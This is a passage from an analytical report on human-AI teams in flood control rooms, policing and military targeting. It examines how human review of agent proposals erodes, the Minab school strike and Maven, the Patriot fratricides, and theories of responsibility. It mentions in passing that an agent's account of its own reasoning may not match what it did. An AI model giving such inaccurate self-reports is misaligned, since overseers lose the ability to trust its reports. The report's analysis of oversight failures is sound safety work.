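An agent's good results in one function are also a poor guide to how it will perform in another. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a robotics task rated at 30 hours of expert work in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent that has written fifty good summaries may still misread a tide table, even though a coordinator could reasonably expect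 it to read one correctly.

A commander's example can encourage unplanned use too. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". Militarnyi's *Some U.S. Military Personnel, Including Generals, Begin Using Generative Chatbots for Decision-Making* reports that he was using the technology to analyse how he makes military and personal decisions. Blaze Media's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI* reports the Army's reply that he was helping it explore how AI could strengthen decision-making. Some outlets said the tool was ChatGPT, although Blaze Media notes that the original report did not. His remarks do not show that a chatbot chose any military action. If the Army had asked him to experiment, the use was planned, but it is hard to tell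 from outside whether anybody has assigned a function.

General chatbots are now also built into ordinary office software, which makes it harder to tell an outside tool from an approved one. According to Kent Police's written procedure, the basic version of Copilot comes with the standard licence that most of the force's users have. Derbyshire County Council warns its staff not to assume that built-in AI features are approved. An organisation can therefore acquire a general-purpose agent by renewing a licence, before anyone has decided what to use it for.

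### How a check wears away

A team can lose a human check without adding new software or a new function. Suppose the flood-room agent proposes crews and the coordinator must approve each proposal. In her first week she compares every proposal with the map. After 200 good proposals she only glances at the map, and a month later she clicks "yes" as soon as the box appears. The agent now makes the decisions that the written procedure assigns to her.

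Unlike automation bias, which can affect a single decision, this is a slow change in who does the job. It reinforces itself because a person who checks less finds fewer errors, which makes the agent seem more reliable than it is. The table applies the invented review curve from the hypothetical headquarters to an agent that makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong.

| Seconds spent on each | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate the reviewer sees |
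|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 49.7 | 0.3 | 5.0% |
| 60 | 31.6 | 18.4 | 3.2% |
| 30 | 19.7 | 30.3 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 42.3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 46.0 | 0.4% |

The agent is equally bad in every row, but it seems twelve times better to a reviewer who has cut her time from five minutes to five seconds, so she has a reason to cut her time again. She would learn of her mistake only from outside information, such as a crew's report that it has reached a closed road.

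A supervisor can use the approval records to spot when a coordinator may have stopped checking the agent's proposals. If the agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a careful reviewer has only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding nothing to reject in 100 proposals. A coordinator who has approved 100 in a row has therefore probably stopped checking, unless the agent has improved. The supervisor can find out which by planting a few errors, as in the tests before the agent entered service.

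### For and against improvising

No plan foresees every function an emergency will need. Suppose the flood room receives a message in Polish, nobody on shift reads Polish, and the interpreter will call back in 40 minutes. The room's language-model agent was assigned to summarise English reports, but it can translate the message in seconds. The message reports a smell of gas and two children upstairs. It would be hard to defend waiting for the interpreter because the plan did not assign translation to the agent.

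An organisation can also learn from improvisation what its plan lacks. Staff who try an agent on a new job may find something as useful as the rarely used manual control in Johnson and colleagues' robot contest. Nichols says he learned to give agents clear aims by failing at it on his own computers at home, where a mistake could not hurt anyone else. Strict prohibition may also be ineffective. Copilot's use in the West Midlands seems to have been unauthorised already, so another rule against it might only have made staff more careful to hide it.

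However, nobody has tested an improvised function, and there may be no record of its use. West Midlands Police took six weeks to tell the Home Affairs Committee correctly where the West Ham match came from. With a record of the search, the force would have needed only minutes. The people who rely on the result may also not know that an agent produced it. A commander who reads a fixture in a police report will probably assume that a colleague looked it up.

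The coordinator handling the Polish message knows that she is acting on a machine translation, can recall the boat by radio, and will hear from the interpreter within the hour. The false match was even easier to check, since a list of past fixtures would have exposed it, but nobody had that job. An improvised use is therefore defensible when the people relying on it know about it and a named person checks the result before it does irreversible harm.

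A detective in Derbyshire is under investigation over a use with much higher stakes. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports allegations that the detective had a chatbot produce case paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) names the tool as Copilot. These remain allegations, but whatever the investigators find, the review shows that undeclared use can create work long afterwards.

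### Other meanings of "ad hoc"

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can cooperate with teammates it has never met, without agreeing a plan first. In 2010 Peter Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that does this well, and proposed a way to compare two such agents. The tester takes a competent team, removes one member at random, and scores the team with each agent in the vacant place. The agent with the higher total over many teams and tasks is the better ad hoc teammate.

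Some agents are designed to work with unfamiliar partners and do the work that a new team needs. Ad hoc use, by contrast, involves a function that nobody assigned, even if the agent and the coordinator have worked together for a year. An agent that adapts quickly to new partners would help when a neighbouring town lends its crews during a flood. But a high score for adapting to new partners would not settle whether the agent should decide where those crews go, or whether anybody would know that it had made the decision.

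*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) calls a team "ad hoc" if it forms for one event and then disbands. The paper sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the team members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how they communicate. Five types cover 42 of the experiments.

| Type | How the team works | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | The AI does its part, then one person decides | 18 |
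| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work closely and share the lead | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person leads one AI; they go back and forth because neither can do the whole job | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | 3 |

Hughes and Habli argue that a finding about one type of human-agent team may not hold for another. That matters for unplanned use because a new function can change the team's type without anyone deciding to change it. An agent that recommends crews to the coordinator is an assistant. If she lets it talk to the crews and rearrange their tasks while she does something else, they are closer to an ad hoc dependency team, and her tests of its recommendations are no longer very informative.

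The typology is more useful for its vocabulary than as an overview of the field. One researcher did the sorting, and the search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed work on "human-agent" and "human-autonomy" teams. Only five of the experiments concerned disaster response.

### Rules that staff can follow during an emergency

A control room can allow some improvisation if it writes a few short rules beforehand. The rules below follow from the cases above, and a room should try them in an exercise before relying on them. They start with a list of functions that an agent on the approved system may take on without prior approval. A function belongs on the list if somebody can check the result before anyone relies on it, or if the action it leads to is easy to undo while somebody checks. An illustrative list for the flood room follows.

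| Staff may start at once | Staff need approval first |
|---|---|
| Translating a message, with an interpreter to confirm it | Choosing or ranking crews |
| Turning the shift's notes into a draft handover | Deciding which messages people see |
| Rewording a public notice that a person wrote | Sending orders or warnings |
| Suggesting questions to ask a caller | Supplying facts for a decision when nobody has traced them to a source |

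Existing rules often cover software and data. Derbyshire County Council, for example, forbids staff to use public AI tools for council business or to put council information into unapproved ones. It also forbids automated decisions about people, which is a limit on functions. An emergency service needs more limits of that kind. For a function outside the list, the senior person on duty could give permission for a single incident. The permission should end with the shift so that the exception does not become the normal division of work.

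Checking takes up some of the time an agent saves. If a job takes *h* minutes by hand, the agent takes *a* minutes, and a person needs *c* minutes to check each of *n* claims, then

minutes saved = *h* − *a* − *nc*

Suppose a background note takes an hour to write by hand, the agent drafts it in two minutes, and each claim takes four minutes to check. Using the agent saves ten minutes on a note with 12 claims but adds 22 minutes to one with 20. A team that reports a large saving on the longer note has probably skipped the checks. Police Professional points out that reading a draft and finding it reasonable is a weaker safeguard than comparing it with the original evidence. Asking a second chatbot to check the draft is also a weak safeguard, since both models may have learned the same mistake.

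Staff should declare each use to whoever will rely on the result. A label such as "machine translation, not yet confirmed" is enough if it stays with the text when somebody copies it. In the West Midlands, false claims moved from research notes into a commander's report and then into evidence to Parliament. A label on the notes would have given every later reader a reason to ask for the source.

The log can be almost as short. Police Professional lists questions that a defence lawyer might ask about AI in a case file, and they also suit a control room. They include what information went in, what came out and whether anyone checked every claim.

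| Entry | Illustrative example |
|---|---|
| When and who | 02:14, night coordinator |
| Tool and function | Summarising agent, used to translate |
| What went in | Message 1882, in Polish |
| What came out | Smell of gas, two children upstairs |
| Who checked it, and how | Interpreter by phone, 02:51, confirmed |
| What it changed | Boat 3 left at 02:16 |

The software can save the input and output text, so the coordinator has to write only the rest, which she can do after the boat has left. She should not ask the agent later how it reached its answer and file the reply as a record, because its explanation may not match what it did.

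Within a week, somebody with the authority to change the division of functions should review each new use and either adopt it or end it. To adopt translation, the flood room would test it on old messages, name the person who confirms each translation, and add it to the list of functions. The reviewer can use Hughes and Habli's checklist to see whether the new use has changed who leads or who talks to whom. This approach fits Nichols's proposal to qualify military agents task by task. If the reviewer ends a use, staff need another way to do the job, such as an interpreter who answers at night, or they will probably go back to the agent.

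Staff also need to be able to declare a use without putting their careers at risk. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Colleagues who read that may decide it is safer to say nothing. As far as its legal duties allow, an organisation can promise not to punish honest mistakes in uses that staff declared at the time, and can treat concealment as more serious. It can also compare the log with the software's own records. In a hypothetical case where the records show 400 sessions and the log has 12 entries, staff are not following the rule. This comparison will not detect a chatbot on somebody's phone.

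After the Maccabi case, West Midlands Police stopped using Copilot "until further notice" and planned force-wide training, according to The Jewish Chronicle. By August 2026, police forces across England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work. Police.AI, the national centre whose head called for that caution, was preparing its own tools for building and checking case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. A pause gives a force time to test such tools, but officers still have the same paperwork to finish.

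## Tracing a failure function by function (Minab 2026, Patriot 2003)

When a decision goes badly wrong, people tend to look for a single culprit, either the officer who approved it or the program that suggested it. In a human-agent team, several people and agents have usually shaped the decision by then. An investigator can go back to the team's list of functions and ask four questions about each one that might have prevented the harm:

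- Who performed it, if anyone did?
- Who did the rest of the team think was performing it?
- What information did that person or agent have, and how much time?
- Who could have stopped the error?

Suppose the mother at 14 Mill Lane drowns after the flood-room agent hides her daughter's message. The managers could blame the agent's ranking, or the coordinator for not opening the message. The investigator learns that the coordinator thought a second reader was checking the hidden messages, as planned. But a supervisor had moved that reader to the phones at midnight, and nobody read the hidden messages after that, a gap that a better ranking model would not have fixed.

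The answers should describe what people knew at the time. A warning looks much clearer to someone who knows the outcome, so the investigator needs to find out what each screen showed and when, ideally from a provenance record. The investigator then asks, for each function, whether the harm would still have happened if someone had performed that function properly and everything else had stayed the same. Often several functions could each have prevented the harm, so the method produces a list of missing checks rather than percentages of blame.

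It also matters whether the checks were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that any one source has a 70 per cent chance of showing that a building has changed use. If four reviewers consult four unrelated sources, they all miss the change only 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, of the time. If they all open the same record, they all miss it 30 per cent of the time, even though an organisation chart would show four reviews in both cases.

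### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. At about 9:40, news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, and the teachers began phoning parents to collect their children. One man picked up his son, while two young relatives stayed to wait for their father. Ten minutes after driving off, the man heard the explosions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike happened at around 10:45.

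The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Munitions hit at least five buildings there, and nobody outside the US military knows how many struck the school.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. AP gives state media's total as 168. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports at least 165. Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths in war, spent months matching names from public sources. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. This range is the best supported because it is based on named people, although a search of public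 sources can miss some victims.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said he did not think it was "us". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Cohen's sources say the military's own first assessments indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school.

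### How the building stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and base as one compound, and images from three years later that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A playground and sports markings also appeared. Keeping the military's record of the site up to date was therefore the first function that could have protected the children.

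One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, and nobody updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays this account from a Los Angeles Times report. A US official likewise told AP that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

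The analyst may well have thought that recording the change was enough, and database users may have thought that an important change would reach the database. Both assumptions would have been reasonable, but together they left nobody to copy the information from one system to the other. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing faults.

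Specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. According to a former defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, the designation may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike. An error missed in the first review can therefore remain for a decade.

A second safeguard was the no-strike list, the Pentagon's record of schools, hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office set up at the direction of Congress in late 2022, had been working to update it. Wes Bryant, who led the office's assessments of civilian harm, told AP that the list was well known to be out of date, and that the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the office's size. His account doesn't establish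 whether the office would have reviewed Minab in time, but the cut removed people who looked for protected sites without also having to produce targets.

CNN's sources said that the target-development platform alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. This is the most serious finding against the commanders, because they had been warned that the intelligence was old, while others relied on a record they had no reason to doubt. But the accounts describe warnings about the age of the data on many sites, not a warning that this building was a school. The experiments on false alarms also suggest that people easily dismiss an alert that appears on a large share of entries. Designers could have made the alert harder to ignore by having the platform keep a target off the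 strike list until somebody had checked it again.

The last chance came shortly before the attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers would normally look over such targets in the final 24 to 48 hours and, if they saw anything odd, ask for computer vision to compare old and new images. Without that comparison, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to suspect anything. US doctrine also includes a separate, optional procedure, target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command carried it out at Minab.

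The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and an ordinary internet search could have found it. If searching the web and comparing images took 30 minutes per site (an illustrative figure), checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts working two twelve-hour shifts each. That is a real burden just before a war, but a small one for a military that had planned for such targets for decades. Starting with the oldest records would have reduced it further.

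### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work. The programme's main product for commanders and their staff is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the system as a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

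Maven's computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets. A user can select one, see which weapons or aircraft are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models (so far, Anthropic's Claude) summarise documents, answer questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Across the four stages of a decision, Maven automates most of the information gathering and much of the analysis, recommends how to strike, and leaves the order to a person.

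According to Albergotti, the system condenses hours or days of work into minutes. A Pentagon official said that staff previously had to use eight or nine systems to get from a detection to an attack. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

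On the first day of the Iran war, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but its evidence is about output, and a cell can produce targets faster while the same share of them are wrong. If 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, the military could have used a little of the saved labour to check old records.

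### Two readings of the Minab failure

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame people and data. They say the compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed small changes in the images and public information about the school. If they had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list. Albergotti argues that an AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information than human analysts.

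Bloomberg published a different account in September 2026, based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the investigation as finding a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence and misclassification of the site, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Where the two accounts conflict, Bloomberg's deserves more weight, because its sources had six more months and could draw on an inquiry that Albergotti's sources could not have seen in March.

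The sources also disagree about what Maven did with this target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. It also reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. These statements could all be true if the site was already in the database, Maven moved it up a list for that day's attacks, and a commander then approved it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used the system to identify top-priority targets, which is consistent with this sequence.

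Changing one factor at a time helps to separate the two readings. If the record had been correct and the software the same, the school would probably have survived. It is unclear whether the school would have survived if the record had stayed the same but Maven had not been used. The building might have been hit anyway, since it looked like part of a naval base on a long-standing list. But a headquarters that could strike only 100 targets on the first day would have had to leave out nine in ten of those it actually struck, and a small base in Minab might have been one of those left out.

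More generally, the two causes multiply each other. If a military strikes *N* targets, a share *q* of the records are dangerously wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the bad ones, then

mistaken strikes = *Nq*(1 − *c*)

If *q* is 1 per cent (an invented figure) and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the bad records, 100 targets lead to 0.2 mistaken strikes on average, and 1,000 targets lead to two. If the reviewers are hurried and catch only half, 1,000 targets lead to five. Old data makes each strike riskier, while speed raises the number of strikes and, as in the example of the overloaded headquarters, can weaken the review. So even if the database caused the disaster, the software may also have contributed, and vice versa.

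Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake is therefore beside the point. A program might have found the school in seconds if somebody had given it that function and access to the right sources. The later changes to Maven suggest that nobody had, or at least that the program performed the function poorly.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven with Cukor as its director, has supported parts of both readings. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He also warned Albergotti of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

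### After the strike

Learning from a failure is also a function, and here it broke down for several months. The US military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. The first two, which determine whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged, took less than a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. By early July, nobody had ordered this review. One US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had superseded it and that the two could not run at the same time. Another source said they could have, if commanders had wanted it.

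The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April, and Central Command then held on to them. Officers had interviewed the people involved in the strike, but only a handful of staff could see the interviews. Commanders still attacking Iran could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir eventually made dozens of changes to the system, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has strengthened its rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

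These changes address the right function, but Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it detects that a base has become a school, a person has to change the record, just as somebody needed to in 2019. An anomaly flag that no one has a duty to resolve could be ignored, like the warnings that commanders bypassed. Central Command would need to name the person who resolves each flag and keep the target off the list until it is resolved.

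The investigation was still unpublished in late October, so outsiders cannot establish what Maven displayed about the school, who dismissed the warnings, or how long anyone spent on the final review. Hegseth had said it would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and about two dozen senators had demanded an unclassified account. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that a UN mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict.

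### Maven's early years in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether Maven increases civilian harm in general. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date.

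| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

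Even a much clearer rise would not show that Maven caused it. Shortly before the system arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which meant commanders there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths from each. The study has no comparison area where the rules loosened but Maven was absent, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

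Shabibi acknowledges these limits and concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence the technology reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers advocates who say it did. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, which published the analysis jointly, that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. The company was speaking about Maven in general and gave no figures with which to test the claim. The Pentagon could test it by comparing civilian harm in strikes with and without the system under the same rules.

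Shabibi also describes one case in which Maven's part is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account. If he is right, the agent correctly detected a vehicle, and the failure was in working out who was inside, which is a separate function from detection.

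### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two coalition planes. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Official reviews of these failures were made public, unlike the Minab investigation.

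The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), goes through the functions much as described above. The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq might have. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning its crew.

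The battery's crew believed a missile was heading straight for them and had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

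The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the whole system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Designers had made Patriot largely automatic so that it could cope with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. If the software recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one (an invented rate), 29 per cent of its alarms would still be for friendly aircraft. In a war with as many missiles as friendly flights, practically every alarm would be true. A crew trained for that kind of war would trust the system far too much in Iraq.

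The F/A-18 case was a fatal instance of mode confusion, in which the system had more authority to fire than the officer assumed. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, relates in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer ordered launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, so an order meant only as preparation was in effect a decision to fire.

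The people planning the Minab attack had far more time to check their information than the Patriot crew in the Tornado case. A crew that thinks a missile will hit it in a minute cannot call around to find out who is flying nearby, so others have to provide that information beforehand. A school does not move, and the planners had days before the war, and years before that, to find out what it was. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would help a Patriot crew only if it also had better information, and at Minab a person with full control could still have approved the strike from the same outdated record.

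In both cases, though, someone elsewhere had the missing information. Other units knew where friendly aircraft were, and an analyst had noted the school. The table shows where each function seems to have failed. For Minab, the assumed holder of each function is inferred from official duties, because the accounts of the people involved remain secret.

| Function | Assumed holder | Actual holder | Missing check |
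|---|---|---|---|
| Minab: move the 2019 finding into the target database | The analyst, or the database's staff | Nobody | A link between the systems, or a named person to transfer each change |
| Minab: keep the no-strike list current | The civilian-protection office | No longer that office, after the cuts | A replacement team before the cuts took effect |
| Minab: re-verify old intelligence | Senior commanders and their staff | Nobody; commanders bypassed the warnings | A hold on each old target until somebody rechecks it |
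| Minab: notice that sources disagree about a site | Analysts, perhaps with Maven's help | Unclear; Maven gained more of this function later | A comparison of new images, old images and public listings |
| Minab: confirm the target before the strike | Reviewers in the last 24 to 48 hours | Unpublished | Mandatory vetting from a source other than the old record |
| Tornado: classify the radar track | The software, which the crew trusted | The software | Criteria based on the missiles Iraq might have |
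| Tornado: recognise a friendly aircraft | The automatic query and reply | Nobody, once the reply failed | A shared picture of friendly flights |
| F/A-18: decide whether to fire | The officers in charge | The software, in automatic mode | A rule that launchers become ready only in manual mode |

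## Deciding who answers for what the team does

An investigator can trace a failure to particular functions without settling who should answer for it. In the hypothetical drowning at Mill Lane, where nobody was reading the messages the agent had hidden, the question "Who was responsible?" could mean any of four things.

| Question | Possible answer at Mill Lane (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused the death? | The flood, the agent's low score and the empty desk |
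| Who is to blame? | The supervisor, if he knew nobody would replace the reader and had another choice |
| Who is liable, meaning who must pay or face punishment under the law? | The council that runs the room |
| Who is accountable? | The head of the control room, who must explain the death to the family and may lose her post |

Software can cause harm, but it cannot deserve blame, pay compensation or lose a job. Those burdens often fall on different people or organisations. An employer usually has to pay for harm its staff negligently cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a head of service may resign over a subordinate's mistake.

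An organisation can decide in advance who will have to explain how each function was carried out, but not who will deserve blame, because that depends on what people know and do at the time. If an inquiry confuses the two and finds nobody to blame, it may conclude that nobody owes those affected an explanation. Staff also have good reason to refuse the job of explaining if inquiries treat whoever holds it as the culprit.

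### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

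In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon kills the wrong people, the programmer can reply that it was designed to act independently and that the buyer knew the risks. The commander can reply that the weapon chose its own target. The weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow believes a war can be fought justly only if somebody can take responsibility for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

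The best reply to Sparrow is that people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they could not predict the particular mistake. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and uses it near a town anyway, has chosen to put the people who live there at risk. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to the commander, but it is hard to see why if the commander was free to leave the weapon behind. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, adds that developers and political leaders also set the limits within which such a weapon acts, and can share responsibility for its actions.

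This reply works for most agents in use today. If a language-model agent behaves differently after an update, somebody still decided to install the update without retesting the team. The reply is weaker when everybody took proper care and a rare error killed someone anyway. Then nobody may be to blame, as sometimes happens with medicines and bridges, though the organisation can still owe an explanation and compensation.

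In the known failures at Minab, nobody was responsible for functions such as updating the target database, a problem an organisation can fix by naming someone. These failures did not depend on a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict.

### The moral crumple zone

A person can also be blamed for a failure they could have done little to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this often happens to the person closest to an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

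One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for misreading the state of the reactor. A light on their panel had gone out because a valve had been sent the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open, and no instrument showed its position directly. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly an aircraft they had mostly been monitoring.

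Any control room can create a crumple zone by accident. If the hypothetical headquarters sends its reviewers 3,000 recommendations a shift, each approval takes 29 seconds and carries an officer's name. If an approved strike turns out to be a mistake, the officer named on the approval is the easiest person to blame.

The difficulty with the idea is that the nearest person is sometimes really at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US safety investigators found that the car's safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of drivers. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

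Calling her a crumple zone would explain why she alone faced a court, but it would not show that she was blameless. Elish's argument also rests on a handful of famous accidents, so it cannot show how often people get blame they don't deserve. It is most useful as a reason to check whether the nearest person had the information, time, training and authority to prevent the harm. If she had all four and did not use them, blaming her may be fair. If she lacked any of them, investigators should find out who was supposed to provide it. Feigh and Pritchett apply the rule that authority should match responsibility when a team drafts its division of work, and the rule applies equally after harm has occurred.

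### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions to define "meaningful human control". The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

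For the flood-room agent, tracking means that it should choose a different crew when a road closes and should prioritize a woman who cannot climb the stairs over a flooded garage. Tracing means that somebody knows the agent can miss such a woman and accepts that they must answer for it.

On this account, having a person click to approve an action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An agent that moves pumps without approval could meet both conditions for control. The process that led to the Minab strike failed the tracking condition because the fact that the building was a school had no effect on it, and it would have failed no matter how many officers approved the target.

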